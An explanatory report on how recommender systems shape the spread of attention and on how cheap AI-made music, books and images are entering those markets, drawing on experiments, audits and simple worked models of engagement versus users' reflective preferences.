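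The improved system recommended the most popular 5 percent of titles less often, and people played them less. Most of the gain went to what the researchers call the "middle tail," titles ranked below the top 5 percent but above the bottom half. The bottom half barely changed. The HHI fell by 5.7 percent for recommendations but only 1.2 percent for plays, since people can also search for a title or continue one they have started. Viewing time rose by 0.37 percent, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2 percent.

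Aridor and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit when it can't predict what a user would like best. As the system improves, it needs less data to identify a good match. Hits gain little because the system already finds their audience. Niche titles gain little because they have too few plays to learn from and too few potential fans. Titles in the middle gain more because they have enough of both. Some earlier theories had predicted that hits and niche titles would both grow at the expense of the middle.

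But spreading attention doesn't always increase engagement. Chan's *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* describes an experiment in which researchers stopped one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms from recommending some highly popular creators to a random group of users. They watched 1.34 percent less video but uploaded 2.71 percent more of their own. Viewing may have fallen because Chan's team removed popular creators from recommendations whether or not the user would have enjoyed them, whereas the Netflix system moved away from a hit when it found something that seemed to suit the user better.

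A temporary change in exposure can have lasting effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a short-video platform meant to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, overall use rose by 2.18 percent, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

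Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed these videos, it had little chance to learn that these users liked them. The campaign provided the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity videos. This correction may have helped people who were already famous.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare recommenders with different alternatives.

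| Evidence | Alternative to the recommender | Attention across the market | Variety for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar's model | No recommender | Often more concentrated | Can widen |
| Holtz and colleagues' Spotify experiment | Podcasts popular with a demographic group | More spread out | Narrower |
| Aridor and colleagues' Netflix experiment | A slightly older version | Slightly more spread out | Slightly more titles |

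A recommender can concentrate attention more than people's own tastes would, but less than a bestseller list would. Music Lab is consistent with this, because everyone there saw the same sorted list, and that list made success very unequal.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate what would happen if the service replaced its current recommender. Ranking by popularity would cut engagement by 12 percent, and going back to matrix factorization, an older method that infers tastes from patterns in past behavior, would cut it by 4 percent. Either change would also make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 percent but would hardly make viewing more diverse, perhaps because people find the hits without help. These figures are all model estimates rather than results from an experiment on subscribers.

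The studies also measure different things. Netflix's 1.2 percent is an increase in the number of titles, and a person can watch more titles from fewer genres. The market-wide figures count titles or podcasts, not the companies and people that make them. If a studio's biggest hit loses viewers to three of its smaller shows, attention spreads across more titles, but the studio's share stays the same.

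The length of an experiment also matters, because popularity builds on itself. The Netflix experiment lasted 60 days, and both groups shared the same market. Subscribers with the old recommender still chose among titles whose popularity depended mostly on everyone else, so the experiment couldn't show how years of feedback would affect concentration. Music Lab avoided the shared market by using separate worlds, but it covered only 48 songs.

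The Netflix result may not carry over to services that accept uploads from anyone. Netflix chooses its titles before viewers see them, and Poleg, who writes a newsletter on technology and the economy, suggests that a similar experiment on YouTube might turn out differently. YouTube reports an average of more than 20 million uploads a day, and each video starts with no viewing history. On Netflix, better recommendations did almost nothing for the titles with the least data. Similar improvements on YouTube might help videos that already have a modest audience but do little for new ones.

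## What nearly free AI supply has done so far

The AI-made share of a market depends on whether one counts what producers add, what the recommender shows or what people choose. On the music service Deezer, AI-made tracks account for about half of new deliveries on busy days, almost none of the recommendations, and 1 to 3 percent of the streams. There is a similar gap between supply and choice for books, but hardly any for stock images.

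### Music on Deezer

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, according to the company's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days they make up more than half of all deliveries. At nearly 90,000 a day, Deezer would receive about 33 million of these tracks in a year, which is close to the growth of Luminate's worldwide catalog in 2025 (37.9 million).

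AI-made tracks get between 1 and 3 percent of streams. Deezer classed up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 as fraudulent, which usually means that automated accounts played the tracks to collect royalties. If the same proportion held in 2026, real listening to AI-made music could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

But Deezer's rules hold these numbers down, because it removes every AI-made track it detects from its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Listeners therefore come across AI-made music mainly through search, shared links and playlists they already have. Most people don't seem to recognize it by ear. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of participants couldn't tell two AI-made songs from one made by humans. A recommender that treated all tracks alike might give AI-made music a much larger share of listening, but Deezer's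 data aren't enough to estimate how much larger.

The playlists of people who switch to Deezer from other services partly show what happens without Deezer's rules. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who switched in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-made track in their playlists. Among the streaming users surveyed, who were a different group, 74 percent thought they had none.

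A very small share of AI-made music could produce that 57 percent. If each person has saved 500 songs, and every song has the same chance p of being AI-made, the chance of having at least one AI-made song is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This reaches 57 percent when p is 0.17 percent. Most people's collections can therefore contain an AI-made song even if such songs are a tiny part of what they play. It is also unclear whether a recommender supplied these songs or the users searched for them.

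All of Deezer's figures depend on its own detection tool, which it also licenses to other music companies. They cover only fully AI-made tracks, not AI-assisted songs.

### Three times as many books

Monthly e-book releases on Amazon tripled from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) find AI text in more than half of the 2025 releases. Their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, is the newest version of a working paper they first published in January 2026. The May version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, describes their methods most fully.

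For that version they drew a random sample of 331,360 e-books released from 2020 to 2025 across Amazon's 30 categories, and weighted it to represent all ten million. They then ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of them through a detector made by Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI detection and supported the researchers' use of its tool. They counted a book as AI if the detector flagged any part of the preview. The count therefore includes some AI-assisted books but misses books whose AI text begins after the preview.

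The release figures offer a check on the detector. If AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, it would account for 200,000 of the 300,000 monthly releases, or 67 percent. The detector's estimate of AI's share passed 60 percent during 2025, and it was close to zero for books released before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Growth varied by subject. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022 and 5.3 times as many self-help books, but only 1.3 times as many literature and fiction books.

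Readers mostly ignored the new books. Amazon doesn't publish sales, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a measure of readership. Human-written books averaged 82 ratings and AI books averaged 6. Together with the overall average of 59, these figures imply that AI books made up about 30 percent of titles released from 2020 to 2025 but received 3 percent of the ratings. Part of the gap arises because AI books are newer, but they still had 61 percent fewer ratings after the researchers adjusted for this and for differences between categories.

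Judging by ratings, the most prolific newcomers had hardly any readers. The January version of the paper identified 36 authors who had first published in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 books in the eight subcategories it covered in full. One of them had released 456 titles, which had 37 ratings between them, and the other 35 authors had no ratings.

Much of the gap in the number of ratings between AI and human books comes from who uses AI. In the subcategories, over 40 percent of books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent for established authors. AI books released in 2023 got 89 percent fewer ratings than human-written ones, but only 35 percent fewer than other books by the same author. The overall gap had narrowed to 78 percent by 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the improvement in individual authors' AI books to better technology,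 since they found no clear sign that these books did better as authors gained practice.

### More good books, but few better hits

Although the average new book got worse, the 500th most popular new book in a category got better. In the January version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel ranked each month's releases within each category. The top 100 were about as popular as before, while the next 1,000 were more popular than earlier books at the same ranks. In the May version, they found no gain in the top 200. Beyond rank 600, a 10 percent increase in releases was associated with about 12 percent more ratings for the book at a given rank.

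Average quality can fall while the items at most ranks get better. Suppose a market has 1,000 human-made items whose quality, meaning whatever makes people choose an item, follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 100th-best item then has a quality of about 1.28, and the best about 3.09. If producers add 4,000 AI-made items with a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation, the average across all 5,000 items falls to −0.8.

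An AI-made item has to be 2.28 standard deviations above the mean for AI-made items to reach the old 100th-best level. About 1.1 percent of the 4,000 items, or 45, do so. Passing the old best takes 4.09 standard deviations, which about 1 in 46,000 items would reach, so the expected number among 4,000 is 0.09.

| Rank | Quality before AI | Quality after AI | Expected AI-made items at this rank or better |
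|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.09 | 3.11 | 0.08 |
| 10th | 2.33 | 2.38 | 1.4 |
| 100th | 1.28 | 1.46 | 28 |
| 500th | 0.00 | 0.59 | 223 |

AI adds many items to the middle of the market but barely raises quality at the top. AI-made items displace human-made ones from 28 of the top 100 places, yet the 100th-best item is only slightly better than before.

These results depend on the quality of the AI-made items and on how much it varies:

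| AI mean | AI standard deviation | AI-made items above the old 100th-best | AI-made items above the old best |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 45 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 150 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 260 | 13 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |

More variation matters most at the very top. If AI-made items are still worse on average than human-made ones but vary 50% more, 13 of them beat the previous best, compared with 4 if they match human-made items in both mean and variation. A tool that occasionally produces excellent work can therefore displace the top items even if most of its output is poor, whereas a tool that reliably produces passable work would not. The mean seems to have been rising in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, where AI books were absent from the most popular group in 2023 and began to appear among more popular books in 2025.

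In the original example, AI-made items are 80 percent of all items. Under the choice formula from the discussion of superstars, they also get 80 percent of the attention if people choose at random (b = 0). Their expected share falls to about 60 percent at b = 1 and about 35 percent at b = 2. A recommender that ranks accurately on quality can therefore shrink the AI share without any rule against AI. But accurate ranking can also raise that share if AI-made items vary more in quality. With a standard deviation of 1.5, their share falls to about 73 percent at b = 1 but rises above 80 percent at b = 2, because the system finds the few outstanding ones.

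The example leaves out luck and exposure. It assumes that people can find the 45 good items among 4,000, but in a feed most of those items might never get a viewer.

### What readers gained

Economists measure the benefit to buyers as consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would pay and what they actually pay. In the newest version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly." They have revised their estimates a great deal since January, partly because they changed what they were comparing.

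| Version | Comparison | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Books of 2023–2025 with books of 2020–2022 | 21%, or 53% if releases stayed at triple the old rate |
| NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary | The same two periods | About 5%, or 10% at the peak release rate |
| May 2026 revision | All books of a year with only that year's human-written books | 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024, 7.2% for 2025 |

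The January version had no AI detection, so it attributed every difference between the two periods to language models. With AI detection, the May version could estimate what readers would lose if the AI books disappeared and the human-written books stayed the same. This isolates AI's contribution better, but it assumes that human authors would have written the same books without AI. The number and popularity of human-written books stayed roughly stable, which supports that assumption.

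The result also depends on how closely books substitute for one another. The 2025 gain falls to 3.2 percent if readers regard books as near-equivalents, because an extra book then adds little, and rises to 9.8 percent if books are more distinct.

All these estimates probably leave out the effort of searching. The model adds up the value of every available book as if readers could see them all, so in the model, removing the AI books can never make readers better off. It doesn't directly count the effort of looking through twenty bad travel guides to find a good one.

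### AI novels near the top

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram's AI detector and matched the novels with daily Amazon sales. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than 25 percent of its passages.

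| | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light AI text (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These books did far better than the AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out titles that had hardly sold. Even so, books with substantial AI text made up only 10 percent of the books in the top 5 percent by early sales.

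Books with substantial AI text went from almost no sales in early 2023 to about 20 percent of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. By then they made up 31 percent of the new entrants to the top 25 in each genre. One of these books sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's cut. Other producers rely on volume. An author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most 250 per title.

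Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked only the books in their sample, so their top 25 isn't Amazon's own bestseller list. If the sample included one in ten of a genre's new books, its 25th-ranked title would be around 250th in the full ranking, outside the range where Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement. The studies also differ in what they measure, since Reimers and Waldfogel looked at how popular the top books are, while Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at how many of them contain AI text. In the entry example, AI-made items took over a quarter of the top 100 places with little change in quality.

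Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books dilute the market, meaning that the number of books grows faster than the revenue they share. Over the study period, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. But the sample contains no books from before 2023, so its first quarter covers three months of releases and its last covers 39. Even at a constant release rate, the number of books on sale in the sample would have grown 13-fold. Older books also tend to sell less than new ones, so revenue per title would probably have fallen even without AI.

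Their comparison of books at the same age is more convincing. They compared the revenue that books released in 2023 and 2025 earned from advance orders and their first 90 days on sale. Average revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text it fell in seven of eight, so weak AI books can't be the only reason for the lower averages. In the eighth genre, fantasy, supernatural and horror, where AI arrived latest and spread least, average revenue for books with no AI text rose by 35 percent.

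That pattern is consistent with dilution but doesn't prove it. Eight genres is a small sample, and demand for each could have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, and then fell in 2025.

Human-written books had a smaller lead in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library. Subscribers pay nothing extra to borrow a book, so they lose only time if they try an unknown author and dislike the book.

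### More image sales, fewer human artists

The best causal evidence comes from stock images, the ready-made pictures that journalists and businesses license. In December 2022 a large marketplace announced that it would accept AI-made images if artists labeled them, except in certain markets (Goldberg 2026, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*). The excluded markets were mainly images of real brands, where the platform feared copyright claims.

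Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the closed markets as a comparison group. They treated each of 1,841 search keywords, such as "tennis ball," as a separate market, and 395 of these keywords were brand names. If production rose only in the open markets, AI was the likely cause, because both groups shared the same platform, prices and general trends. The table gives the estimated effects from the seventh month after the announcement, by which time the platform had implemented the policy.

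| | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists per month | +89% | −22% |
| New images that sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images that sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

The paper's introduction gives smaller increases, 78 percent for new images and 39 percent for sales, apparently because these are the logarithmic estimates written as percentages without conversion.

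Buyers wanted the AI-made images. The chance of a sale fell slightly more for human-made images than for images overall, which suggests that AI-made ones sold at least as often. The market grew, but each new image had a lower chance of selling. Artists couldn't respond by cutting prices, because every image on the platform costs the same. Competition therefore reduced sales per image, whereas in Rosen's account of superstars, close rivals push down the price.

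Some artists left before the competition arrived. Production of human-made images fell by about 14 percent in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start. The remaining artists uploaded slightly better images, judging by a model that Goldberg and Lam trained on older images to predict sales. This suggests that the weaker artists left.

AI also made the images slightly more varied. The researchers turned each image into a list of numbers describing its content and measured how widely new images were spread around their market's earlier average. The spread grew by about 6 percent in total, while human-made images became about 4 percent less varied. The paper's introduction mentions a 28 to 35 percent rise in variety, far more than this main estimate. The paper has only descriptive evidence on concentration, which suggests that sales among human artists stayed about as concentrated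 as before or became slightly more so.

The comparison is imperfect because 82 percent of new brand images already found a buyer, compared with 24 percent of new images in the other markets. An artist could also have given up tennis balls to photograph branded products, which would make the decline in human-made images look larger than it was. Goldberg and Lam got similar results with other comparison groups, including one designed to limit such spillovers.

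*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a platform where people post anime- and manga-style art. After a prominent AI image generator launched, illustrators who didn't adopt AI as a main tool posted significantly less. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which viewers use to save posts they like. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same style from one picture to the next.

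Established authors on Amazon, by contrast, released more books than before, and Reimers and Waldfogel find that these authors' output of books without AI text stayed stable. This may be because many readers follow particular authors, while someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball will take any good one. Adler's theory predicts this kind of protection for creators whose audience cares who made the work. Most stock photographers don't have this protection, because their buyers usually search by subject.

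## Where engagement and users' own judgments part

Streams, sales and bookmarks, like the clicks and viewing times that train a recommender, record what people chose but not whether they were glad of the choice afterward. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to one faced by a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

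In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that wants only to make its users happy, but can see only how long they stay, can still make them worse off. Critics often blame unsatisfying feeds on platforms that put advertising revenue ahead of users, but this result doesn't depend on that motive.

### Impulse and reflection in one user

In the model, each item has two values for the user. One is its appeal to an impulsive system, and the other is its value to a reflective system that thinks ahead. After each item, the user follows a simple rule:

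- If the item appealed to the impulsive system, the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop.
- If it didn't, the reflective system decides whether to stay or leave.

The reflective system also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that the impulsive system may keep the user there too long. Four numbers describe what happens next:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness."
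- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item the user wants.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead of consuming one more item.

A session has two parts. At first the user wants to be there. The user wants the first item for certain, the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. These add up to 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the reflective system has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive system. One unwanted item follows with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, for an average of p/(1 − p). Therefore:

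session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Each wanted item brings a net benefit of v − W, and each unwanted one costs W:

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and the session length is zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5. The user wants five items, consumes six and has a welfare of 4. The platform then tests two changes to its feed, one that holds the user's genuine interest for longer and one that appeals more strongly to impulse.

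| | Before | Longer interest | Stronger impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.8 |
| p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Items the user wants | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Unwanted items | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Session length | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Welfare | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Sessions get a third longer in both cases, but welfare rises by half in one and falls by half in the other. Platforms usually judge such changes with an A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the groups' behavior. Here the test would correctly measure two extra items per session for each change. Adding users wouldn't distinguish the two changes, because the logs don't record which items people wanted.

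If the platform keeps strengthening the impulse, sessions reach ten items when p is about 0.83. The user's welfare is then zero, and any further increase in p makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions always leave the user with zero welfare. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until the user went "cold turkey."

Impulsive appeal isn't always harmful, since a gripping video may also be a better one. Suppose q stays at 0.8 and v equals 2 + p, so value and moreishness rise together. Welfare is 5 when p is zero and peaks at about 6.5 when p is 0.55 and sessions last 6.2 items. It then falls to zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions last 14.5 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only up to the peak.

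Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. A series of eight instructional videos worth 1.5 each gives the viewer a welfare of 4, while five videos worth 2 each give a welfare of 5. The longer series gets more engagement because it takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

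### What else a platform could look at

Counting visitors can reveal differences between feed changes that session length doesn't show. People differ in W, the value of their other options, and each person opens the app only if W is below a cutoff. In the example, the cutoff is 1.67 before the changes. It rises to 1.75 when the feed holds people's interest for longer, and drops to 1.25 when it appeals more to impulse. In the second case, a platform that counted visitors as well as session length would see people with better options leave. However, a test of a week or two may end before they break the habit.

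Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other clues. If many people leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. A platform could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. But it shouldn't simply minimize unwanted time, because in the example where value rises with moreishness, users with no unwanted time have a welfare of 5, below the peak of 6.5.

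Offering more choice has a similar trade-off. A longer list of suggested videos is more likely to include something worthwhile, but also something the viewer can't resist. If each thumbnail has an independent 10 percent chance of triggering an impulsive click, a row of ten has a 65 percent chance of triggering at least one.

Users can try to teach the recommender what they want, but they have to give something up. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music at work but listens longer when the service plays a favorite artist. The listener can skip that artist's songs to show the service what kind of listener they are, but they lose any enjoyment the songs would have brought. A "not interested" button reduces this sacrifice, and the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter's 2023 formula gave that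 signal a high weight.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues treats the reflective system's judgment as what the user really wants, and it leaves out habits that build up over time. They don't estimate p or q for any real platform. Finding out how far engagement and judgment differ in practice requires asking users.

### What Twitter's ranking chose in 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 American Twitter users about the tweets in their own feeds. All said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. This chronological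 list shows roughly what people would see based only on the accounts they chose to follow.

Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

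The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings varied in the chronological list.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other side | | +0.24 |
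| Reader's view of own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking selected much angrier tweets, but readers felt slightly happier (+0.12) as well as sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that good moods bring users back. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets' content in place of the readers.

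The last row is the most direct comparison of engagement with users' own judgments. Overall, people liked the tweets Twitter's ranking chose slightly better than the newest ones, but among political tweets, it picked ones they wanted less.

### What a ranking by stated preference would have shown

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person said they wanted to see such tweets. A "yes" scored 1, indifference 0 and a "no" −1, and the ten highest-scoring tweets formed a new feed. These tweets were happier than Twitter's selection, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

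Almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new feed also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. It made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. People who get the political posts they ask for may therefore see fewer opposing views. Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. There, engagement ranking showed people more of their own group, and stated preferences reduced the imbalance.

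Breaking ties differently avoided much of the problem. Many tweets had the same score, and the original version ordered them at random. Ranking the tied tweets without hostility first produced a feed with far less hostility and no extra tilt toward the reader's own side.

The re-ranking analysis was exploratory and drew on few tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had already selected. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large 2020 election survey, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling.

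### Seven weeks on a different feed

The audit compared feeds at a single moment, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, followed people for about seven weeks. In the summer of 2023, they paid active US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

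Turning X's algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Turning it off lowered engagement by 0.06, which was not quite statistically significant. Neither change had a detectable effect on wellbeing, though the results for turning the algorithm on are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a drop of about 0.1 standard deviations. The model predicts more use without more wellbeing when a feed appeals to impulse, but the experiment can't confirm that explanation. The survey also asked about satisfaction with life, which depends on much more than whether someone's time on X was well spent.

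People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of policy priorities and views on current events. The change seemed to come from Republicans and independents. People who switched the algorithm off didn't move back. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change in either group.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. Users who got the algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. People who chose the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The change in whom people followed suggests that the Twitter audit may have understated the algorithm's total effect, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because its chronological lists came from accounts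 that people had found partly through the algorithm.

The algorithmic feed also showed users more posts that many others had liked. The median post had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organizations made up 11 percent of the algorithmic feed and 27 percent of the chronological one, while entertainment made up 52 and 42 percent. These figures can't separate how much of the gap in likes comes from the algorithm selecting posts that were already popular and how much comes from the likes posts gain when the algorithm promotes them.

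### What has changed at X

Both sets of data are more than three years old. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023 and predicts about sixty now. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the transformer making the predictions comes from Grok-1, a language model by X's sister company xAI. Social Media Today notes that the new system gives more weight to viewing time. The effects on anger and hostility could now be larger or smaller than in 2023.

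Newer data from September and October 2024 still show a gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the posts in 715 American users' feeds with those users' answers to a standard questionnaire on 19 values, from humility to hedonism. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

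Engagement conflicted with users' values mainly in replies, because people often reply to argue. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but that the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes and reposts. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but the study was observational, so it can't establish whether they argue more or had more to disagree with on X.

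In response, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that angry replies had been bringing people more "ragebait." Bier wrote that in July 2026 X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost," and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The August weights count such replies only four times as much as others (20 to 5), so the boost may have added 15 points instead of multiplying the weight by 15.

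An X executive quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* says outsiders can now run parts of the ranking code themselves. That should help researchers check such claims, although they would still need to ask real users what they want. In an experiment reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ranked Twitter feeds by values that users had chosen, and the new order had almost nothing in common with the old one.

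### Young adults and their ideal news feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first spent a minute with a mock feed of eight news posts, reacting to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

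The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues left out the four people who didn't have one. Their definition was also broad, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post but gave that type of post no more than one coin. With ten coins for eight posts, even a person who liked all of them equally would have to give most of them just one.

In interviews, participants arranged up to 15 Facebook posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. They also kept a mix of political views, unlike the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit. The tasks may explain the difference, since it is easier to choose balanced news for someone else, with a researcher listening, than to want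 to read one's political opponents.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two deliberately thought like a social media company. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources were reliable. Even sincere people can therefore build feeds that don't match their stated preferences, if they can't recognize which posts do.

### The case for engagement

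Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so people can describe the person they would like to be. Someone who asks for documentaries and watches comedies every evening may lack self-control, or may have overstated how much they like documentaries. People may also name the respectable choice, or answer carelessly, especially after rating twenty posts in a row. Some have no settled preference. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study said that a person might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others.

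Platforms also collect orders of magnitude more records of engagement than survey answers, so a recommender that relied on surveys alone would have little data on most users and items. Engagement is also harder to fake by hand, because a person needs an hour to fake an hour of viewing but only a second to give a false survey answer. Automated accounts remove that protection, as the fraudulent streams on Deezer show.

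It also isn't obvious that recommenders should always put users' reflective preferences first, since people value enjoyment too. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted to want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. When recommendations followed their ideal preferences, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

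That experiment also weakens the case for clicks and viewing time, because paying and coming back are behavior too. In the two-system model, people use the reflective system to decide whether to open the app, but the impulsive one can prolong the session. Epstein and colleagues' results fit this distinction: the accounts people had chosen to follow matched their values much better than the posts they replied to. The strongest evidence against engagement ranking therefore concerns quick reactions, particularly to politics, and is a weaker reason for platforms to distrust deliberate actions such as following an account or paying for a subscription.

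### Whether cheap AI content widens the gap

A larger supply gives a recommender more items to choose from, which can help or hurt users. Suppose each video has "pull," which keeps people watching on impulse, and "worth," which is how they would judge it on reflection. Both follow bell curves with an average of zero, and worth has a standard deviation of 1. Since both keep people watching, the recommender shows the video with the highest total. The table gives that video's expected worth.

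| How pull relates to worth | Best of 10 videos | Best of 1,000 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Varies equally, unrelated | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| Varies twice as much, unrelated | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| Varies twice as much, correlation of −0.6 | −0.19 | −0.40 |
| Highest worth available | 1.54 | 3.24 |

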